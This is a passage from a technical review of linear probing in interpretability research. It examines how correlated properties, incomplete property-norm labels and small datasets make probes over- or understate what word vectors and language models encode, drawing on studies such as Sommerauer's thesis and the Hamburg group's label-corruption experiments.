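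The rise in accuracy with $\kappa$ undermines the probe's results even if the vectors contain some trace of negation, which 50 percent accuracy from a linear probe can't rule out. A researcher who had only the dataset with the highest $\kappa$ would have reported that the model represents negation, even though the probe fails to detect it once the correlation is gone.

The same thing happened with artificial sentences, where the model had learned to detect number words and the probe was trained to detect sentence length. In another test, the vectors did contain the probed feature, and the probe reached about 94.5 percent accuracy when the two properties were uncorrelated. Its accuracy still rose with $\kappa$, so a correlated property can inflate a probe's score even when the vectors contain the feature.

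Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a similar test without controlling what the model had learned. They first trained an ordinary probe on their image classifier, for example to detect horses. They then collected 50 pictures that the probe had mistaken for horses and used these as the "horse" examples for a second probe, so its training data contained no real horses. When tested on real examples of each of the 148 properties, these second probes were right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing.

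The two kinds of probe also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By comparison, ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same pictures, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity comes from the procedure, because the false horses are by definition pictures that contain whatever the first probe responds to. It is also debatable how much of this is a mistake, since cows and horses both have four legs and a hide, and a probe that responds to those is at least responding to parts of a horse. But given these figures, 81 percent accuracy probably doesn't show that a probe has found the property it is named after.

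Two real, distinct properties can share a direction in the same way. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" were nearly the same.

### How much correlation does it take?

Mueller and colleagues came closest to measuring a threshold. They used generated sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and topic. The full training set has 382,459 sentences. To correlate two properties, the researchers increased the share of sentences that have both.

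They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which have roughly 70 million and 2 billion parameters. For each property, they trained a logistic regression probe on the middle layer, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They then tested the probes on 1,007 sentences in which all the properties were uncorrelated, and measured how closely each probe's output followed the true labels. This test is harder than the usual one for property norms, where the held-out concepts come from the same table as the training concepts, so having a tail is correlated with being an animal in both sets. With uncorrelated test sentences, a probe for scientific topics would fail if it had actually learned to detect positive sentiment.

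The probes did worse above a correlation of 0.5, but they still outperformed every kind of sparse autoencoder until the correlation passed 0.9. One autoencoder variant, which trains on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a lower but steady score up to 1.0. It can do this because it assumes that only a few properties change from one sentence to the next, and separating completely correlated properties requires a further assumption of this kind. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers with a well-chosen method may not need to worry about correlated properties unless the correlation is nearly complete.

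This result is compatible with the lemma, though it sounds far more reassuring. The lemma implies that the probe puts some weight on the wrong feature, but a small weight barely changes a score. The lemma's condition is also hard to meet in such a large dataset, because the correlated feature has to give the right label for every example nearest the boundary. With thousands of exceptions in the training data, some are likely to lie there and break the correlation, as the bat does. The sentences are easy to classify, too. When the training data had no correlations, each probe was almost perfect on its own property and at chance on the others, so the right features were strong and the wrong ones could add little.

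Property norms give a probe far fewer exceptions to learn from. Even if only 1 percent of the 382,459 sentences were exceptions, there would be about 3,800 of them, whereas the tail example has 32, all animals without tails. For two properties that are each true of half the examples, a correlation of 0.5 means that a quarter of the examples are exceptions, and a correlation of 0.9 means that a twentieth are. In the tail example, the correlation between having a tail and being an animal is 0.85, which is well into the range where the probes got worse even with all those sentences to learn from. Pairs like this are common in the norms, so the threshold of 0.5 is best read as optimistic for datasets with a few hundred rows.

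### Birth years and first jobs

Larger models have the same problem with facts they learned from ordinary text. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) studied four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The properties were numbers instead of yes-or-no labels: the years in which people were born, started work and died, and the area, population, elevation and coordinates of places. The probes therefore predicted a number, using a form of linear regression that first compresses the vector to a few dimensions.

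Birth year and the year of starting work have a correlation of 0.98 in a sample of about 8,000 people from Wikidata. The exceptions are people such as child actors and painters who started late. The probe trained to predict the year of starting work predicted birth years more accurately than the probe trained on birth years did.

Part of the explanation may be that the model, when asked a question such as "In what year was Ada Lovelace born?", represents the year it is about to give in the same way whatever the property. The work probe, which the researchers applied to the vectors for birth questions, would then be decoding a general scale of years, and the model need not have mixed facts about birth with facts about work. But Takagi and colleagues also gave the models the name alone, so that every probe received the same vector, as in the noun-only studies of property norms. In the 8-billion-parameter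 Llama model, the average correlation across different properties was only slightly lower with names (0.21) than with questions (0.25).

To find out what a probe for one property adds beyond the other, they used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities go together once a third is held constant. Let $a$ be the correlation between the probe's predictions and the tested property, $b$ the correlation between its predictions and the other property, and $c$ the correlation between the two properties themselves. The partial correlation for the tested property is then

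$$\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{(1 - b^2)(1 - c^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the year people started work, which looks excellent, and 0.92 with their year of birth. If the two years have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, the partial correlation between the predictions and the year of starting work, controlling for year of birth, is about −0.02. The predictions would then contain almost no information about when people started work beyond what follows from when they were born.

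The real results were lopsided. In the smaller Llama model, the birth-year probe had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year at its best layer, and stayed below 0.2 for starting work. The probe for starting work had a partial correlation below 0.2 with its own property and above 0.4 with birth year. Similarly, the area probe picked up a good deal of population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store the more commonly mentioned fact more strongly and mix the less common one up with it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, but with less mixing than the smaller Llama model.

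Their calculation holds only one correlated property constant at a time, and they say it does not extend to several at once. This limit is tolerable for years of birth and work, but "has a tail" correlates with having fur, four legs and a backbone, and a probe could combine any of these.

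## When does a probe overstate a model's knowledge, and when does it understate it?

Coextensive properties get the same probe score, and Misra and colleagues conclude from this that probes overestimate a model's knowledge of some properties and underestimate its knowledge of others. The claim about overestimation is much easier to defend than the one about underestimation. A shared score can be too high for both properties at once, and when it is too low, the cause is usually something other than coextension, such as faulty labels or too few examples.

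### Can knowledge and probe scores share a scale?

Suppose that, on the probe's scale, a model's knowledge of which things are animals is 0.95 and its knowledge of which things can breathe is 0.60. A single probe score of 0.97 would overstate both, and a score of 0.95 would overstate only the knowledge of breathing. The two opposite errors that Misra and colleagues describe occur together only if the score falls between 0.60 and 0.95, where it overstates the knowledge of breathing and understates the knowledge of animals.

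An F1 score measures how well a classifier sorts vectors, and it isn't obvious that a model's knowledge can be measured the same way. One way to get a comparable score for the model is to ask it whether each of the 521 concepts can breathe and calculate F1 from its answers, using the same labels and formula as for the probe. The result will depend on the wording of the question. A model may also fail to use information that its vectors contain, so a gap between the two F1 scores doesn't necessarily mean the probe is flawed.

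The other option is to compare the probe's score with what it would score on the same vectors if it could use only features that depend on the tested property. Kumar and colleagues approximate this by training a "clean" probe on examples that all have the same label for the correlated property, so the probe can't use that property to tell them apart. For "has a tail", where the correlated property is being an animal, that would mean training on animals alone. This is impossible for "can breathe", because every animal has the label 1 and everything else has the label 0. The comparison therefore still makes sense for coextensive properties, but we can't make it with a dataset in which the two properties always have the same label.

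### Why the error usually goes upward

On the second scale, let $s_p$ be the best score that a probe can reach using only features that depend on breathing, and $s_q$ the best score using only features that depend on being an animal. The two columns of labels are identical, so a classifier that scores $s_q$ on "is an animal" also scores $s_q$ on "can breathe". An unrestricted probe can use either kind of feature or both, so its best possible score $S$ satisfies

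$$S \ge \max(s_p,\, s_q)$$

The best possible score therefore never understates how well either property is encoded. It overstates the less well encoded property by at least the difference between the two, which is 0.35 in the example. A similar result holds for properties that overlap only partly, such as having a tail and being an animal.

Probes fall short of the best possible probe in practice, so their results depend on which features they learn to use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented the feature that had been easier to decode before training much more strongly than the other. They represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture.

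Those networks were learning their own features, though, whereas a probe works with fixed vectors. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that linear models are much less prone to this. They generated data with one reliable feature and one less reliable feature with larger values. Networks with a layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the larger feature, but linear networks stayed close to the ideal classifier.

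This weakens the idea that a logistic regression simply picks the easiest property. But Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 training examples with 100 numbers each, whereas property norms offer about 500 concepts, often with longer vectors. Holstege and colleagues showed that in that situation the penalty on large weights pushes the probe towards directions of high variance. Even the ideal classifier uses both features when they are correlated. A probe on property norms therefore probably uses a mixture that leans towards the easier property, which is enough to inflate its score.

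*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured how strongly a probe can respond to a property other than the one it was trained to detect. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 percent of the time. He then applied the probes to reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. With vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. All of these probes were statistically tied for the best performance on service.

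The best of them had an AUC of 0.966. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In real product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated, his probes for negative sentiment began to respond to words like "I" and "my". This systematic effect mostly disappeared when the two were uncorrelated in the training data, so the probing data caused most of it.

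### Missing labels

Property norms can also make a probe understate a model's knowledge, because people leave out obvious properties. In the answers for "turtle" that Devereux and colleagues print, only 3 of 30 participants wrote that it eats and only 2 that it has a head. That is just enough for the Cambridge norms to include both properties, but under the stricter cutoff of the McRae norms both would be labelled as absent. Even with the lower cutoff, the Cambridge norms have gaps. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, point out that they list falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Sommerauer adds that "has legs" is missing for owl, duck and eagle.

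"Can breathe", which participants listed for only 6 of the 152 animals, shows how much damage this can do. (That is the figure in *COMPS*. In *A Property Induction Framework*, Misra and colleagues give the same figure for "has a mouth", and the arithmetic would be the same.) Suppose a classifier correctly answers "yes" to all 152 animals and "no" to everything else. Against the original labels it has 6 correct yeses, 146 supposedly wrong ones and no misses:

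$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 6}{2 \cdot 6 + 146} \approx 0.08$$

A classifier that answers "yes" to only three of the six listed animals, and to nothing else, does far better:

| answers "yes" to | F1, original labels | F1, completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| all 152 animals | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 3 of the 6 listed animals | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A probe trained on the original labels would be unlikely to resemble the first classifier. Only 4 percent of the animals in its training data are labeled 1, so it would probably learn to predict "no" for nearly all of them and get an F1 close to 0. That score would be almost no evidence of whether the model's vectors distinguish things that breathe from things that don't.

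The repair in XCSLB made the column for breathing identical to the one for "is an animal", so the probe now overstates knowledge of breathing instead of understating it. The score rises from near 0, which even a model that knew all about breathing would have received, to the score for animals, which would be high even for a model that knew nothing about breathing.

Completing the labels can make some properties easier to separate. For example, once beer bottles are labeled as having long necks, "has a long neck" no longer applies only to animals. Completing the labels makes properties harder to separate when they belong to every member of a category and to nothing else in the dataset.

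Sommerauer and Fokkens tried a different fix, adding verified negative examples. They derived some of these by logic, so because food doesn't have wheels, every food became a negative example for "has wheels". As a side effect, the F1 of their logistic regression on word2vec vectors rose from 0.23 to 0.75 for "is black" and from 0.57 to 0.88 for "is dangerous".

Better labels don't explain all of the improvement. The cleaned datasets also had a larger share of positive examples, so always answering "yes" would already give an F1 of about 0.49 for "is black" and 0.77 for "is dangerous". Sommerauer and Fokkens suspect that the classifier for "is black" mostly learned to tell categories apart, since many of the black things were animals. "Made of wood" reached 0.84, but animals and food made up much of its negative set. For these two properties, cleaning the data probably replaced a score that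 understated the model's knowledge with one that overstated it. The result for "is dangerous" is more convincing, with an F1 of 0.86 on a smaller set that relied on people's judgements and had more varied negatives.

### Knowledge that the probe misses

Even with perfect labels, a probe may have too few examples to find what is in the vectors. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out when a weak result means anything, in a study of probes for social bias. If a probe is only guessing, its AUC on held-out data with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples still varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

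$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

For "is an animal", with 152 positives and 369 negatives, the standard deviation of the AUC under guessing is about 0.03, so an AUC above roughly 0.55 would be significantly better than guessing at the 5 percent level. The average property in XCSLB has only about six positives, which raises the standard deviation to 0.12 and the AUC threshold to roughly 0.70. A probe for such a property could reach 0.65 without being distinguishable from guessing, and that result would not be evidence that the model lacks the information.

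A linear probe can also miss information because of the shape of the encoding. It measures distances in a straight line, so if a model arranges its vectors on a curved surface, two groups that are far apart along the surface may be much closer by the probe's measure, as two cities on opposite sides of the Earth are closer through the ground. On a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, the straight-line distance can't exceed the diameter, $2/\sqrt{\kappa}$. Hai and Li found that this limit applies only to linear probes, so nonlinear ones can recover some of what a linear probe misses.

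A shortage of positive examples can be mistaken for a curved class boundary, though. On the original Cambridge labels, Sommerauer and Fokkens's logistic regression had an F1 of 0 for "made of glass" and 0.08 for "has seeds", while a small neural network reached 0.28 and 0.46. On the cleaned and better balanced datasets, which covered other properties, the two methods nearly tied on everything except "is yellow". Much of the earlier gap therefore probably came from having few positive examples, which pushes logistic regression towards answering "no" every time.

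A noun can also be ambiguous. The Cambridge participants saw "organ (musical instrument)" and "seal (animal)", but a fixed vector for "organ" also reflects sentences about kidneys and livers. Sommerauer and Fokkens tested this with words like "chicken" and "rabbit", which name both an animal and a food. They trained classifiers on words with only one of the two meanings, then tested them on a set that included the ambiguous words. F1 was 0.88 for "is an animal" but only 0.36 for "is food", less than half the score from always answering "yes". A model that computes a new vector for each sentence might recognize the food meaning in "We had chicken for dinner", so a low score for the bare noun can understate what it knows.

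These causes can produce both errors that Misra and colleagues describe. If a shortage of examples lowers the shared score from 0.95 to 0.85, the score understates the model's knowledge of animals by 0.10 and still overstates its knowledge of breathing by 0.25. The identical labels explain only why the two scores are equal, so the underestimate for animals must have another cause, such as the shortage of examples.

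### Comparing properties, layers and models

Comparisons between properties are the least reliable, because the errors vary by property. One property may have gaps in its labels, another may have only six positive examples, and a third may closely match a category that the model encodes well. Categories tend to get higher scores than attributes, and Sommerauer suggests this may be because many other properties correlate with a category. The ranking could still be right. When Misra and colleagues compared sentence probabilities without a probe, the highest accuracy was 71 percent for categories and between 43 and 57 percent for the other types of property.

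Scores averaged over many properties are even less informative. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which every concept in the McRae norms was given random categories, so that a raven could become a fruit, but kept its other properties. The overall prediction results did not change. Categories are only some of the properties in the norms, but they are among the most important, so a score that stays the same when they are all wrong is a poor guide to what a model knows.

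Errors are more predictable in comparisons between layers. Suppose a model's vectors distinguish animals from other things from layer 2 onwards, but represent breathing only from layer 10. The probe's score for "can breathe" will rise at layer 2. The inequality for $S$ applies at every layer, so the score follows whichever property is better encoded there, which makes the tested property seem to appear too early. Gaps in the labels lower the scores at all layers, so the peak may stay at the same layer.

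Comparing models on a single property looks safer. Every model faces the same concepts, the same labels and the same gaps, so one might expect the errors to cancel out. They do so only if the models encode the correlated property in step with the tested one. Here are two imaginary models that do not, with probes that reach the higher of the two values:

| | knowledge of breathing | knowledge of animals | probe score for "can breathe" |
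|---|---|---|---|
| model A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| model B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Model B knows more about breathing, but model A scores higher on the probe. If the two models separated animals equally well, their scores would be the same despite this difference in knowledge. The ranking is reliable only when the model that knows more about breathing also separates animals better. That is plausible for a large and a small model of the same family, but it is still an assumption.

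Gaps in the labels don't affect all models equally either. In the table of F1 scores above, scoring against the original labels ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. Limited data can also favour one model over another, because the unavoidable error grows with the number of dimensions in which the relevant vectors actually vary, and that number can differ between models.

In Klein's results on restaurant reviews, the best probes for service had almost equal AUCs, 0.966 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.979 with Gemma-2-9B. But with the probes that did best in development, rewriting the opinion of the food moved the service score by 69 percent of the gap between good and bad service for Qwen and 41 percent for Gemma. Gemma also did better on reviews that praised either the food or the service and criticised the other. On those reviews, the near-best probes had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.82 with Gemma and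 0.44 to 0.69 with Qwen.

In this case, the ordinary scores ranked the two models correctly but made the difference between them look much smaller than it was. A researcher could not have corrected for this by assuming that one model always relies more on the wrong property, because on biographies of surgeons and nurses the probes for Gemma were slightly more sensitive to gender than those for Qwen. Checking the ranking required reviews in which the two opinions disagreed. For "can breathe" and "is an animal", the equivalent check is not possible with the norms, because they contain no concept that has one property but not the other.

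## What have experiments with property norms found?

Most properties in the norms have exceptions, though "can breathe" and "is an animal" do not. A few researchers have used these exceptions to test whether a probe for flying detects flying or merely birds and aircraft. The two most direct studies, from 2018 and 2022, used word2vec's fixed vectors. They are outdated as evidence about today's language models, but researchers still train probes on the same kind of labels. A 2025 study used BERT, but only its input vectors, and another from the same year included a language model with 2 billion parameters.

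### Probes against nearest neighbours

Sommerauer and Fokkens compared two ways of finding the concepts that have a property. One was a probe, either a logistic regression or a small neural network. The other used only general similarity. It averaged the vectors of the training concepts $P$ that have the property,

$$m = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{c \in P} h(c)$$

and answered "yes" for the $n$ words whose vectors pointed most nearly in the same direction as $m$. They tried values of $n$ from 100 to 1,000 and kept the best one for each property.

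For "can fly", $m$ lies between birds, insects and aircraft, so the neighbour method can succeed only if the things that share a property are also alike in other ways. A probe can put most of its weight on a few numbers in the vector, so it could pick out both wasp and helicopter if those numbers carry information about flying. If both methods failed, Sommerauer and Fokkens thought that the vectors probably lacked the property. If both succeeded, general similarity might explain the result. If only the probe succeeded, they took this as a sign that the vectors encode the property itself.

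They first ran both methods on the original Cambridge labels. Scores tended to be higher for properties whose concepts are similar to one another. The rank correlation between score and similarity (Spearman's, where 1 means the same order) was 0.72 for the neighbour method, 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.59 for the network. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.95 for "makes music", which is true almost only of instruments, and 0.17 for "is heavy", which is true of many different kinds of things. The lower correlations for the probes fit the idea that probes can go beyond general similarity. For "is worn", for example, logistic regression scored 0.86 and the neighbour method 0.47. Even so, the probes did best on properties that nearly coincide with a kind of thing.

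They ran the main test on their cleaned labels and wrote down their predictions beforehand. They expected danger, killing and cooking to be learnable because these affect how things interact with the world, but did not expect the same of colours or being made of wood. The table gives their F1 scores on the cleaned sets. The last column shows the F1 score for always answering "yes", calculated from the number of examples in each set.

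| | neighbours | logistic regression | always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| is dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| is black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| is red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| is yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute the score for "made of wood" to the many animals and foods among its negative examples. By the original reasoning, though, it should be the best evidence of an encoded property, because it has the widest gap between the two methods.

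This explanation is convincing, but it also weakens the method. A probe can benefit when the concepts that lack a property form an obvious group, but the neighbour method can't, because it uses only the concepts that have the property. So the gap between the two may come from the choice of negative examples for any property, even one where the gap matched the predictions. Sommerauer and Fokkens counted "is used in cooking" as a success, though its gap is almost the same as the one for "made of wood".

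The neighbour method was also a weak baseline, since it did worse in every row than always answering "yes". It picks at most 1,000 words, evidently from a vocabulary much larger than the dataset, and so misses most of the scattered things made of wood. A fairer comparison, which Sommerauer and Fokkens mention as future work, would be a classifier whose only input is a word's similarity to $m$.

The best evidence for the probes comes from the property "is dangerous". The probe's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 on the smaller dataset with more varied negative examples, compared with 0.76 for always answering "yes". The score should have dropped sharply if the probe had depended on an easy contrast between categories. Scores for "does kill" and "is found in seas", the other two properties with such a dataset, were about as stable.

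Some individual results are also impressive. Most of the dangerous things in the dataset were weapons or animals, yet the probes also classified cocaine and hepatitis C as dangerous. They classified the rhinoceros as dangerous but not the giraffe or zebra, although all three are large African plant-eaters. The neural network correctly rejected "imitation pistol" and "screwdriver". A probe that detected only weapons and animals could not have produced these results, but one that detected a handful of narrower kinds, such as guns, hard drugs and infectious diseases, could have.

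### A dataset built against shortcuts

In the doctoral thesis *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, Sommerauer (2022) returned to the question with a dataset designed to make a word's category a less useful clue to its properties. The dataset covers 21 properties, with between 84 and 165 usable words for each. Where possible, the words that have a property come from different categories, so the things that fly include birds, insects and aircraft. The words that lack the property resemble ones that have it. For example, penguins can't fly but resemble puffins, which can.

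This worked well for red, round, black and blue, where the things with the property were on average no more similar to one another than to the things without it. It worked less well for "used in cooking" and "wings", where the things with the property still formed a recognisable group.

Sommerauer trained a logistic regression and four small neural networks on three sets of word2vec vectors, which came from Wikipedia, a news archive and Google News. To interpret the scores she added a control task, which is a comparison task with made-up labels. It shows how well a probe can score without the information that the researcher is looking for. Control tasks usually assign labels at random, but her version makes the made-up labels follow similarity:

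1. Pick a random word from the property's dataset, whether or not it has the property.
2. Add the word most similar to it, then the word most similar to that one, and so on.
3. Stop when the chain is as long as the property's list of positive examples. Label the words in the chain 1 and all the others 0.
4. Train and test the probe on these labels, and average the scores over ten chains.

A chain for "fly" might start at penguin and run through albatross and gull. The words in a chain resemble their neighbours but need not share any particular property, so a probe can score well only by using similarity to the training words. Probes did well on this control task, with an average F1, weighted over the "yes" and "no" classes, between 0.75 and 0.82, compared with 0.57 for random vectors. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its control score, so a positive value means it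 did better with the real property than with similarity alone.

Seven properties had positive selectivity on all three sets of vectors: "fly", "juicy", "lay eggs", "square", "used in cooking", "wheels" and "wings". Nine had negative selectivity on all three, including "black", "blue", "green" and "red". "Yellow" was the only colour with positive selectivity on any set, and only on the Wikipedia vectors.

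"Dangerous" also beat the control only on the Wikipedia vectors, and not on the Google News vectors, which had produced the encouraging result in 2018. The control was hardest to beat there, perhaps because Sommerauer had used the Google News vectors to build the chains. Still, this greatly weakens the best evidence for the probes.

Negative selectivity does not prove that the vectors lack a property. A chain can reproduce part of the real task, and on average about 70 percent of a chain's words came from one of the two original classes. The control is then partly the real task with some wrong labels, which makes it harder for a probe to score better on the real task than on the control. The small datasets might also cause negative selectivity, because a probe can hardly learn a property from 40 examples if the signal is faint.

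Sommerauer tested the second possibility with what she calls a ceiling task, which uses information that word vectors are known to contain. The probe has to separate words for women, such as "nun" and "actress", from words for men or for people of either sex. For almost every property, she drew a gender dataset with the same size and proportion of positive examples. On the Wikipedia vectors, the probes had clearly positive selectivity on all of these gender datasets, so small, unbalanced datasets can't fully explain why the probes failed on colours.

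Gender is an unusually strong signal, though. In the news archive, "actress" and "herself" were among the words that best distinguished the contexts of female words from those of other words. The ceiling task shows that about a hundred words are enough to detect a signal this strong, but a weaker, real trace of redness could still go undetected.

### Test words with the wrong neighbour

In the most informative part of the thesis, Sommerauer found the most similar training word for each test word and checked whether the two had the same label. For "duck", the most similar training word was "rabbit", and rabbits can't fly. A probe that detects flying should classify "duck" correctly anyway, but a probe that relies on similarity will tend to get it wrong.

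On the Wikipedia vectors, accuracy on words with an opposite-label neighbour was below 50 percent for 10 of the 21 properties. On the news archive it was below 50 percent for 16. Adding up her counts over all the properties gives the following totals:

| | nearest training word has the opposite label | nearest training word has the same label |
|---|---|---|
| properties, Wikipedia vectors | 132 of 267 (49%) | 641 of 716 (90%) |
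| properties, news archive vectors | 108 of 270 (40%) | 647 of 725 (89%) |
| gender, Wikipedia vectors | 174 of 216 (81%) | 697 of 716 (97%) |

A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training word would score 0 percent in the first column and 100 percent in the second, so the probes did more than copy. But on the words that best separate a property from general similarity, they were about as accurate as a coin toss on Wikipedia and worse on the news archive. The gender probes lost far less accuracy on such words, so a probe can still classify a word that is close to one with the opposite label.

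For "fly" on the Wikipedia vectors, the probe correctly classified 5 of 12 words with an opposite-label neighbour and 33 of 36 with a same-label neighbour. Judged only by its total, 38 of 48, the probe would seem to do quite well. The thesis is inconsistent about whether this probe beat the control task. One table lists "fly" among the properties with positive selectivity on Wikipedia, but another does not mark it.

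The probe made seven mistakes on the opposite-label words, all on words labelled as able to fly: duck, pheasant, jet, bomber, twinjet, machine and toy. The last two hardly count as mistakes, since most machines and toys don't fly. The three aircraft all had "interceptor" as their nearest training word. The dataset labels interceptors as unable to fly, presumably because the word has other meanings, but that label looks wrong for the aircraft. Still, a probe that had found information about flying should have been able to classify "jet" correctly despite one odd label on a nearby word.

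The samples for single properties are also small. The gender set that matches "fly" in size had seven words with an opposite-label neighbour, and the probe was right about four of them, which is hardly better than 5 of 12. For "square", the probe was right 3 times out of 3 on Wikipedia and once out of 5 on the news archive. The totals are more trustworthy, although label problems affect them too. For example, the dataset labels wolves and deer as swimmers but lions and llamas as non-swimmers.

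Classifiers for two properties did well on both sets of vectors. The classifier for "used in cooking" correctly labeled 14 of 16 opposite-label words with the Wikipedia vectors and 9 of 10 with the news archive vectors, and the one for "lay eggs" correctly labeled 6 of 7 with both. These would be the best candidates for properties that the vectors really encode, but Sommerauer had already marked the datasets for both properties as risky because their positive examples cluster together and differ from the negative examples in word frequency.

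Sommerauer suspects that the probes learn fine-grained semantic categories rather than the properties themselves, but says this needs a larger analysis. A probe for flying, for example, would have learned something like the categories of songbirds, waterfowl and aeroplanes. A faint signal for flying mixed with a strong one for categories would produce similar results, and the lemma of Kumar and colleagues gives a reason to expect such a mixture.

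Sommerauer's analysis of the texts used to train the vectors supports her suspicion. Word2vec learns from the words around a target word, up to two on each side in her models. She looked for neighbouring words that distinguish concepts with a property from similar concepts without it. For most properties she found some direct evidence, such as "wooden" near the names of things made of wood. But the strongest candidates for what the probes had detected were indirect evidence. For example, names of birds appear near names of other birds, and names of aircraft appear near "pilot". Vectors trained on such text will group birds together and aircraft together, whether or not anyone writes that they fly.

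The probes in this experiment had better training data than probes trained on ordinary norms. The data included many pairs like puffin and penguin, similar concepts that differ in a property, which should make a probe less likely to rely on broad categories. The probes apparently relied on narrower categories instead.

### Random properties and wrong categories

In *Prediction is not Explanation*, a group at the University of Hamburg corrupted the labels and checked whether the scores fell. The group used BERT's layer 0, where the model looks up a stored vector for each word or piece of a word. Like word2vec's vectors, these are unaffected by context.

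The procedure differs from the probes described so far. A single model predicts all the properties at once, after compressing BERT's 768 numbers to a few dozen. The main version is a linear method called partial least squares regression. For each held-out concept it ranks all the properties, and the score is the F1 of the ten highest-ranked ones. The group did this for the McRae norms and for the larger Buchanan norms, which cover 4,436 concepts:

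| labels to predict | input | McRae | Buchanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| real properties | BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| real properties | the same labels | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| random properties | BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| random properties | the same labels | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| random numbers in every cell | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the second row, which the group calls the upper bound, the model receives a concept's full list of properties as input and has to predict the same list. It scores only 0.27, although one might expect a nearly perfect score.

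The score is low mainly because 67 percent of the McRae properties each belong to only one concept. When that concept is held out, the property's column in the training data contains only zeros, so the model can't learn to predict the property. Limiting predictions to ten properties doesn't explain the low score, because a perfect top ten for a concept with 13 properties would still have an F1 of about 0.87.

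A score of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that BERT's vectors contain a quarter of what people know about ravens and tables. The gap between 0.25 and 0.18 also isn't evidence that BERT encodes the McRae properties better than the Buchanan ones, because the limits differ too. But "upper bound" is a little too strong, because a long list of mostly zeros is an awkward input, and vectors that group concepts more usefully could conceivably score higher.

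In the third row, each concept has the same number of properties as before, but they are chosen at random. The group concludes from the score of 0.10 that the method can partly predict random information. But BERT's vectors can't contain random assignments made up years later. If each of the 2,526 McRae properties were equally likely to be assigned, ten guesses would include a correct one for only about one new concept in 20, and the F1 would be about 0.005. A score 20 times as high suggests that some properties remained much more common than others. The model could then do fairly well by ignoring BERT's vectors and guessing the common properties for every concept. The group did not include a baseline that always names the ten most common properties, which would show whether this is right.

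The result still matters for anyone who uses this score, because a model may score 0.10 without any information about the concept. But it does not show that random properties are as predictable as real ones. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping group, says that the shuffled properties reached nearly the same scores as the real ones. In its table, however, the shuffled properties score 0.10 against 0.25 for the real ones on McRae, and 0.06 against 0.18 on Buchanan.

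When the group gave the McRae concepts random categories, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. For a concept with 13.4 properties, the average, that is a drop from about 2.9 correct answers in the top ten to about 2.7.

The group takes this to mean that the method is insensitive to the most important part of a concept's meaning. A weaker interpretation fits the results equally well. Once the categories are random, the model can no longer predict them, so other properties move up into the top ten. For a raven, these might be having wings or a beak. Because these properties are still correct, the average hardly changes, even if the model predicted the true categories very well before. A separate score for the categories would distinguish the two interpretations, but the paper gives only the overall score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether any single property can be decoded.

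A third test used the Binder norms, where people rated words on scales such as brightness and taste. The group replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, so "ant" and "taste" get a 2. The rank correlation between predictions and labels was 0.71 with these meaningless numbers and 0.74 with the real ratings. Part of the reason may be that the length of a scale's name is the same for every word, so a model can get much of the ranking right without learning anything about the word. The group attributes the high correlation to the large number of ties.

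The group then measured how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbours in the norms were still among its neighbours in the predictions, instead of counting correct properties. For the Binder norms, the share was 56 percent with real ratings and 30 percent with the length differences. They conclude that the mapping recovers which concepts are similar, but not which properties make them similar. Sommerauer's results with opposite-label words suggest the same for individual properties.

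### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The Hamburg group argues that its conclusions extend to any vectors, because the limits come mainly from the norms and the method. This is largely right for the upper bounds, which don't involve BERT. A property that belongs to only one concept will be unlearnable in every layer of every model. But the tests with random properties and wrong categories used only layer 0, so they don't show what would happen in later layers, where the vector for "raven" reflects the sentence around it.

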